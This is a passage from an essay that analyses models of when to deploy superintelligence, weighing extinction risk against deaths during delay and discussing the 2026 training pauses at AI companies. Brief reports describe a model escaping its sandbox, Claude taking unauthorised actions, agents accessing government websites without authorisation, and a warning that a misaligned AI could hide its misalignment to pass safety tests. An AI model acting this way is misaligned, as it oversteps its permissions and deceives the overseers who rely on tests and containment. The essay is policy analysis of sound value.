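| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once the risk is at most | Delay if the risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
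| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, a year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk while 2.5% of people die, so waiting isn't worth it. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it is down to 1% in less than two years, and there is little left to wait for. The longest delays come in between. (For a risk of 95% falling by 1% a year, the paper gives a delay of 14.3 years, but its own formula gives 31.4.)

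The model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes the same death rate at every age, so an average of 40 remaining years implies that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. That would be 200 million of eight billion people. But the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to 62 million a year, or slightly under 0.8%. The actual rate is lower because most people are unlikely to die soon, and death rates climb steeply in old age.

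Whether to wait another year depends only on the death rate in that year. At the actual rate, and with a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6%, not 19%. If the risk is 20% today, the best delay rises from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because today's population would be older by then and dying faster. Counting lives in the first year also supports waiting. The risk falls from 20% to 18%, which saves 160 million people in expectation, while 62 million people die, about 50 million of whom would have survived an immediate launch.

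### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds a 3% discount rate, which shrinks the value of distant centuries much more than that of the next few decades. Discounting alone lowers the now-or-never limit from 97% to about 44%.

He next assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and finally that additional life has diminishing value. He models the diminishing value with a relative risk aversion (γ) of 0.26, which makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power of 0.74. This γ describes attitudes to length of life, so it isn't comparable with Jones's γ of 1 to 3, which applies to consumption. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

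| Assumption added | Now-or-never limit | Delay if risk is 20%, falling 10% a year | Delay if risk is 50%, falling 10% a year | Delay if risk is 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | none |
| γ = 0.26 | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

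A higher discount rate always means a longer wait if life would be no better after the launch, but it can mean a shorter one if life would be much better, because impatient people want the better life soon. Even so, a better life can justify only so much risk. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching until the risk was down to about 34%. Beyond a certain point, the priority is living to see the new era, and launching too early or waiting too long reduces the chance of that.

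These delays still end in very dangerous launches. In the last row, people who start with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

A γ of 0.26 is probably too low for a gamble with one's whole life. Bostrom takes it from health economics studies, which typically find that the value of a life grows with its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. He also remarks that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would refuse that coin toss but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, a gamble that most healthy people would surely refuse too.

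Suppose instead that a person would accept at most a 10% risk of death to double her remaining years, which implies a γ of about 0.85. Without discounting or any gain in quality, her break-even risk for 1,400 years is 42%, compared with 93% for someone with a γ of 0.26 and 97% for someone neutral about risk. Even this estimate extrapolates from a choice about decades to one about centuries, which nobody has ever faced.

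### Pausing after AGI exists

In Bostrom's next model, people can no longer launch whenever they like, and safety no longer improves at a constant rate. Its first phase is before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In the second, developers have a working system but have not yet deployed it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the second phase begins, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them, and to slow down as the easiest problems run out. In his scenarios, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, then 25% for one year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

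In one scenario, AGI arrives in five years and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months, and the risk at launch is about 8%. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 15%. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout his results because he assumes that progress slows at those points, so the precise lengths mostly reflect the schedule he chose. Still, it is plausible that if safety work is most productive just after AGI arrives, that is the best time to pause.

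This can even be a reason to reach AGI sooner. If people in the 20% case could have AGI immediately, they would do best to take it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. They would launch four years earlier than in the original scenario, with a risk of about 10% instead of 8%. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But hurrying is much worse if nobody can make the pause happen. Developers who got AGI immediately and launched without a pause would face a 20% risk, compared with about 12% if they had taken five years to reach it.

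The best length of pause also depends on the death rate during it. If ordinary medicine cut mortality to the post-launch level as soon as AGI arrived, the best pause would rise from 3.6 months to 1.3 years in the 20% case, and from 1.3 years to 6.1 years in the 50% case. Waiting could make sense even before a breakthrough arrived. Bostrom suggests that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of us would still be alive. If near-AGI systems instead made the world more dangerous, through new biological weapons or war, shorter pauses would be better. He considers this more likely than the medical improvement.

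One commenter complained that Bostrom modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated the chance of a medical breakthrough without superintelligence. Bostrom replied, without giving a number, that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of full AGI might speed it up. He saw this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

### Letting tests decide

Nobody will know the launch risk exactly, but safety tests can provide evidence about it. In Bostrom's model of testing, the risk starts at one of seven equally likely levels between 1% and 99%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

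If AGI already exists, the average of the seven risk levels is 50%, and safety work lowers it to 40% by the first test. Passing the test lowers the developers' estimate of the risk to about 24%, while failing raises it to about 64%. They shouldn't fix a launch date in advance, because the right date depends on the test results.

Testing can make the average launch later and safer, or earlier and riskier. In one scenario, it delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years after AGI arrives and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety work stays productive for longer, developers without tests would wait 6.3 years as a precaution. With tests, they launch after 4.2 years on average, and the average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility rises by 3% or 4% in each scenario, because developers launch sooner if a system passes and wait longer if it fails.

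These gains depend on dangerous systems failing safety tests more often than safe ones do. Häggström warns, in another context, that a misaligned superintelligence may hide its misalignment and its intelligence. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing tests, a pass would be little or no evidence of safety. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

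### The old, the poor and the "full cup"

In all these models, people who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. They have less to lose, and many won't live long enough to see better odds. This is why Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that this narrows the gap in remaining years without closing it.

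People also care about one another, but he thinks this makes little difference, since a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they may accept an earlier one for hers.

The argument for speed reverses on the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little, so a successful launch is worth less. The young become the worse off because they haven't yet had their 70 years, and they have the most to lose from a failed launch. Someone aged 30 who could otherwise be sure of reaching 70 would accept no risk of death for a longer life alone, but would accept a risk of up to 50% if the launch also made her remaining years twice as good.

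Bostrom rejects the view. He suspects that it appeals to us because old age now brings illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which a successful AI would cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that life is still valuable after 70, but not that the thousandth year would be worth as much as the seventieth. For that claim he relies on a picture of people who stay young, with friends and family around them, in an ever more interesting world.

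### Whether the calculation leaves out what people want

The paper shocked Häggström because Bostrom had done so much to make the distant future central to thinking about extinction. Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". If readers object that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one perspective implies, but policymakers may still take the conclusions at face value. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which analyses they publish now and which they postpone.

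Bostrom answered the same charge on LessWrong. He said the person-affecting view might be one component of a better, more complex view, and that the components are worth studying separately. He admitted that people may well quote the paper out of context. He also pointed out that his earlier papers had taken the impersonal perspective, which he thinks is even further from how governments decide. His defence of the method is good, and the paper says it doesn't support any particular policy. But its abstract says that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", without adding that this depends on whose interests count.

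Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the same discussion that earlier generations could have used this reasoning. Suppose people in 1500 had faced a gamble with a 97% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. Under the now-or-never formula, they should have taken it, and almost certainly none of us would have been born. Bostrom replied that governments care much more about their current citizens than about possible people in the far future. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out. Habryka seems right, and as we saw, even a modest weight on future generations lowers the break-even risk.

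Existing people may also want things that a count of their own years of life leaves out. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit mentions wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom answered that concern for children is offset by concern for parents, and that superintelligence might explain the world to us better than anyone does now. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis he had put off.

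To estimate how much that wish could matter, another commenter reran the simplest timing model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk from 19% to about 6%. If they would give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case where waiting makes AI safer. The short delays therefore depend on people being unwilling to give up even a tenth of their life expectancy.

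Häggström doubts that most people would accept anything like the risks in the paper. He thinks the average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking to live to 1,000, would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. When launching carries a large risk of killing everyone, he considers it unacceptably paternalistic to reply that people don't understand their own interests. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom told Kulveit that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but that it still helps to analyse the trade-offs for her. That is a fair account of what the calculations can do, as long as the people at risk are then asked for their consent.

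### Whether the 1,400 years matter

Several commenters thought 1,400 years of life was an arbitrary figure. One expected that a million or a billion years would justify an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. That is true in the now-or-never model, but not in the timing model. There, with the launch risk falling by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches 18.6% for a gain of 1,400 years, or 19.2% for endless life. The difference is small because a longer life adds equally to the loss from dying during the wait and the loss from dying in the launch.

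Lower figures for the years gained make more difference. If success would add only 20 years to the present 40, people should wait until the risk was about 6%. If the risk started at 20%, the wait would be almost 11 years, the same as in the recalculation with actual death rates.

The assumption that everyone receives the treatment may also be wrong. If only a tenth of people received it, and nothing else improved, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and the now-or-never limit would still be 77%. But the other nine-tenths would run the same risk of death and gain nothing.

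### Pauses in Jones's model

In Bostrom's model, the main drawback of waiting is that people die in the meantime. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an extension of Jones's paper, Tom Houlden (2024) examined pauses in a model where AI brings wealth but not longer lives, so the drawback of waiting is that people get rich later. While the AI runs, it brings 30% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year. During the pause, and after the planner switches the AI off, the economy grows by 2% a year. Each year of pausing lowers the AI's annual risk by about 10%.

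Houlden originally found that a pause was worthwhile only if γ was close to 1. In that case, a five-year pause lowered the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%. With a lower discount rate, the best pause was 13 years, which lowered the annual risk to 0.27%. With a γ of 2 or 3, it was best not to pause. In August 2025 he reported that his code had settled on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. After the correction, it is best to pause with a γ of 2 or 3 as well.

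With a γ of 2, the same set-up gives a pause of about 14 years at a 2% discount rate and about five years at 4%. This makes more sense than the original result, since a planner with a high γ gains little from getting rich sooner.

Houlden cautions that pausing makes AI safer only if people invest in safety during the pause. The same caution applies to Bostrom's results, since both models assume a rate of safety progress without providing evidence for it.

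### How a pause could go wrong

All these calculations treat the launch date as something we can choose. Bostrom lists many ways that trying to choose it could backfire. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it could set off a sudden and more dangerous leap in AI.

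A pause might also never end. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, waiting a few more decades will always be in their interest, and later in their successors' interest. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

He compares three kinds of pause. A leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, and this pause would end on its own when a rival caught up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt the military or stay in force after it was no longer needed. An international ban could close such loopholes, but it is the most likely to become permanent, and enforcing it might require a dangerous concentration of power. He finds the first kind relatively attractive, though he estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead.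 That lead might be long enough for the 3.6-month pause in the 20% case, but not for the 1.3-year pause in the 50% case.

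## Repeated risks and the pace of deployment

Bostrom's models include only one launch. In practice, companies release one AI system after another, each more capable than the last, and nobody knows in advance which could kill everyone. A limit on risk therefore has to work for a series of decisions, including some about whether to wait just a few weeks.

### One limit for the whole series

Scott Aaronson puts his own "Faust parameter" at a 2% risk of extinction. Häggström reports that when Aaronson proposed the term in 2023, he accepted that much risk because many other things threaten to destroy humanity anyway, and he hoped AI would save us from them.

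Häggström warns against accepting a 2% risk of extinction for each new model. If that risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, so extinction becomes more likely than survival at the 35th release.

| Extinction risk of each release | Chance of surviving 10 releases | 35 releases | 100 releases |
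|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 84% | 61% |
| 0.058% | 99.4% | 98% | 94% |

Someone who would accept a 2% total risk of extinction and expects 35 equally risky releases can accept a risk of only about 0.058%, or one in 1,700, from each release.

Expected utility can still justify a long series of risks if each one brings enough benefit. Suppose AI would double the value of life in 35 equal steps of about 2% each. The break-even risk for one step is then 1.96%. Accepting that risk at every step adds up to a total risk of 50%, which is also the break-even risk for doubling the value of life in a single launch. It is a mistake to apply a risk limit meant for the whole benefit to a small part of it. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk for everything AI might bring, which gives him no reason to accept the same risk for one model.

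The limit on each release's risk should also fall as people get richer. Under Jones's utility function with a γ of 2, a release that made everyone 10% richer would justify a risk of 1.5% today, 0.7% once consumption had doubled and 0.3% once it had doubled again.

The limit also has to cover all developers together. If five companies each kept the total risk from their own models to 2%, and those risks were independent, the combined risk would be almost 10%.

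But the risks may have a common cause, such as a flaw in the methods that all developers use to align their models. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that the methods fail at the first release and a 98% chance that they always work. The total risk over 35 releases is then only 2%. In a less extreme case, there is a 50% chance that the methods are flawed and every release carries a 4% risk, and a 50% chance that no release carries any risk. The first release still carries a 2% risk on average, but the chance of surviving all 35 is 62%, compared with 49% if the risks were independent. Survival is also evidence that the methods work. After 35 safe releases, the probability that they are flawed falls from 50% to 19%, and the risk of the next release is less than 0.8%.

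The safe release of earlier models is reassuring only if the next model resembles them. Häggström thinks safety testing has seemed to work mostly because models haven't yet been capable enough to test it fully. If a flaw becomes deadly only when an AI can overpower us, we learn little about it from the safe release of weaker models.

### Waiting for information

If a launch kills everyone, nobody can correct the mistake, whereas people who wait can usually still launch later. Waiting is therefore especially valuable when they expect to learn more about the risk and what they learn could change their decision.

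Suppose the extinction risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and a year of research would show which. Leave aside the deaths during that year. If a is 1.1, the break-even risk is 9.1%, so people who had to decide today would decline, because the average risk is 10%. If they wait, they can accept the gamble if the risk turns out to be 1% and decline it otherwise. Waiting is worth

½ × 0.99 × 1.1 + ½ × 1 = 1.04,

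compared with 0.99 for accepting now and 1 for declining permanently.

If a is 2, they should accept the gamble whichever figure is right, so research that only measures the risk has no value to them. It becomes valuable again if they care about future generations. When the further loss from extinction, F, is 10, the break-even risk is about 8%, so the right decision depends on what the research finds.

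Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study this kind of learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology can spread through many sectors of the economy while society learns how harmful it is. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that bear only part of the damage won't choose the best pace on their own.

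Waiting has irreversible effects too, because people die in the meantime. We may also learn little before there is a finished system to study, which is why Bostrom would pause after AGI exists rather than before.

### What a six-week delay costs

If a successful launch would end all of the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, a six-week delay would lead to 42 × 170,000, or about 7 million, more deaths. That is 0.09% of the eight billion people alive, so lowering the probability of extinction by 0.09 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average. If we count all present lives equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than this.

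Six weeks of safety work can achieve this only if the risk is high enough to begin with. If the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, six weeks lower it by 0.12 percentage points, which is enough. At the same rate of decline, a 5% risk falls by only 0.06 points, which is too little.

An average also hides a conflict between people's interests. For the delay to be worthwhile, someone with a 10% chance of dying within a year would need it to lower the risk by about 1.2 percentage points, while someone with a 0.1% chance would need it to lower the risk by only about 0.01 points.

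A six-week delay can cause as many deaths when abundance arrives gradually as when it arrives all at once. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If deaths fall steadily to zero over the ten years after a successful launch, a six-week delay makes every stage of that decline six weeks late and still causes 7 million deaths. Only about 40,000 of those people die during the six weeks, and the others die over the following decade. Even if we discount later deaths by 3% a year, the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay only falls from 0.09 to 0.08 points.

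Fewer people die because of a delay if AI eventually prevents fewer deaths, or if something other than AI determines when cures arrive. If clinical trials and factories are the bottleneck, for example, launching six weeks later might delay cures by only one week.

Counting future people lowers the figure much further, because a short delay only postpones their lives.

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a six-week delay |
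|---|---|
| Success ends all deaths, and only present people count | 0.09 points |
| Success ends half of all deaths | 0.045 points |
| Success ends all deaths, but cures arrive only one week later because of the delay | 0.015 points |
| Success ends all deaths, and future people count ten times as much in total as present people | 0.008 points |
| Success ends all deaths, and Sagan's 500 trillion future people count equally | 0.0000014 points (one in 70 million) |

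### The delays of 2026

In 2026, two leading companies began to delay their own work. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a similar pause at Anthropic. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

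Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and some people in the industry believed that it led directly to the pauses.

OpenAI paused training again in September after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI also held back a finished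 model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once OpenAI weighed that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft; this latest delay did not follow an incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were also moving to safety work.

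Neither company appears to have said what probability of extinction it would accept. Amodei dislikes describing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. He is right that developers can change p, but they still have to decide when it is low enough to go ahead, and "very small" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

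OpenAI has come closer to a method for making that decision. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about how risky the system is. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each generation of models develops new abilities, which makes models harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants. A safety case also needs a standard to meet. Aviation regulators, for example, expect failures that would destroy an airliner less than about once in a billion flight hours. Without a comparable figure for extinction, people who agree on everything in a safety case could still disagree about whether training should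 continue.

Anthropic's six-week delay will probably postpone advanced AI by much less than six weeks, because the company's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate.

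Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop more capable ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. We can apply the earlier calculation to each measure by assuming that it delays the benefits of AI as much as it delays the capabilities.

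| Measure | Estimated delay to advanced AI | Lives lost if success would end all deaths | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days | 0.3–0.5 million | 0.004–0.006 points |
| 14-day wait after every model | about 4 weeks | 5 million | 0.06 points |
| 60–90-day wait after every model | 3.5–5 months | 18–26 million | 0.2–0.3 points |

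The first estimate is for dangerous capabilities, and the other two are for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The second row assumes that developers keep up the 14-day wait as AI takes over AI research. The third assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

The pretraining delay would therefore be worthwhile if better security and alignment lowered the risk of extinction by as little as one in 16,000. But it gives the rest of the world only a few more days to prepare. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes a similar complaint about the 14-day waits. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, those waits add up to only 84 days. Whether that is too little depends on what researchers could do with the time. If the risk is 20% and falls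 by a tenth each year, waiting 84 days would lower it by about half a percentage point, and about 14 million people would die in the meantime. If only present lives count, the gain is modest.

### If rivals carry on

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that AI may soon have to slow down but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In the announcement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he adds that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart from one another, and rarely more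 than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks a pause by the leaders could make AI more dangerous. Safety measures cost money and time, and Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can afford them only with a lead over their competitors. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

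A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose a careful company's launch would carry a 5% risk of extinction, and waiting six months would lower it to 4%. A careless rival's launch would carry a 10% risk, and s is the chance that the rival launches first because the careful company waited. Waiting lowers the overall risk if

(1 − s) × 4% + s × 10% < 5%,

which means if s is below one in six. If the rival's risk were 25%, s would have to be below about one in 21. But if the rival were no more dangerous than the careful company is now, waiting would be better unless the rival was certain to launch first. The case against pausing alone therefore requires the rival to be both close behind and considerably more dangerous. Companies are poor judges of the second condition. Like the rivals who each expected to win the race, two companies can each believe that they are the careful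 one.

The writer Scott Alexander has defended a plan in which the companies most concerned about safety build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. He was arguing against "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the position that people who believe their company is building something that could end the world should stop now, whatever its rivals do, and warn the public. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that Alexander's plan amounts to an ordinary race, since every competitor can say that it must get ahead to do good. Amodei denies that his strategy is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI, but concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

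In a reply quoted by Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies. The dispute is about what to do if neither happens. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, holds that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. The dispute fits the earlier distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them. Someone who gives extra weight to the deaths they cause may refuse to build the AI even if a rival's would be more dangerous. But if we care only about how likely extinction is, a delay helps only if it doesn't let somebody worse launch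 first.

A company can limit that danger by making its pause conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its rivals don't follow. The company could define the pause in terms of its own projects and teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. Irving admits that it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding, and that companies rarely act on such evidence. Still, if the trial pause is much shorter than the company's lead, s should be small.

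Slowing American companies might also slow China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American models Chinese developers draw on would be less capable. Lifland would go further. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so slowing down in one country isn't enough.

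An agreement that covered all serious competitors would make s close to zero. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have all leading developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovered sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model. They would resume once they had analysed the abilities and taken adequate precautions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for collective action by companies, combined with government measures that change the companies' incentives and make them easier to monitor.

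### If the pause never ends

A pause that binds everyone avoids the problem of rivals but may be harder to end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress, because rapid progress in AI depends on a surge of investment that would be difficult to restart. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

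Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt to AI is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares people who worry that it will to someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She thinks stopping AI too little is far more dangerous than stopping it too much.

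A pause could be a mistake if it is too likely to become permanent. Suppose it would lower the extinction risk from 10% to 5%, but has a probability w of never ending. If a is 2 and only present people count, launching now is worth 1.8, while pausing is worth (1 − w) × 1.9 + w. Pausing is therefore better if w is below 11%. If a is 35, that threshold falls to about 5%.

If humanity's future is also at stake, the answer depends on whether humanity can survive without superintelligence. Suppose a is 2 and F is 10. If humanity would keep that future without AI, launching now is worth 10.8 and a permanent halt is worth 11, so the pause is better even if it is certain to become permanent. If humanity would otherwise die out, as wolajacy expects, a permanent halt is worth only 1, and the pause is better only if w is below about 6%.
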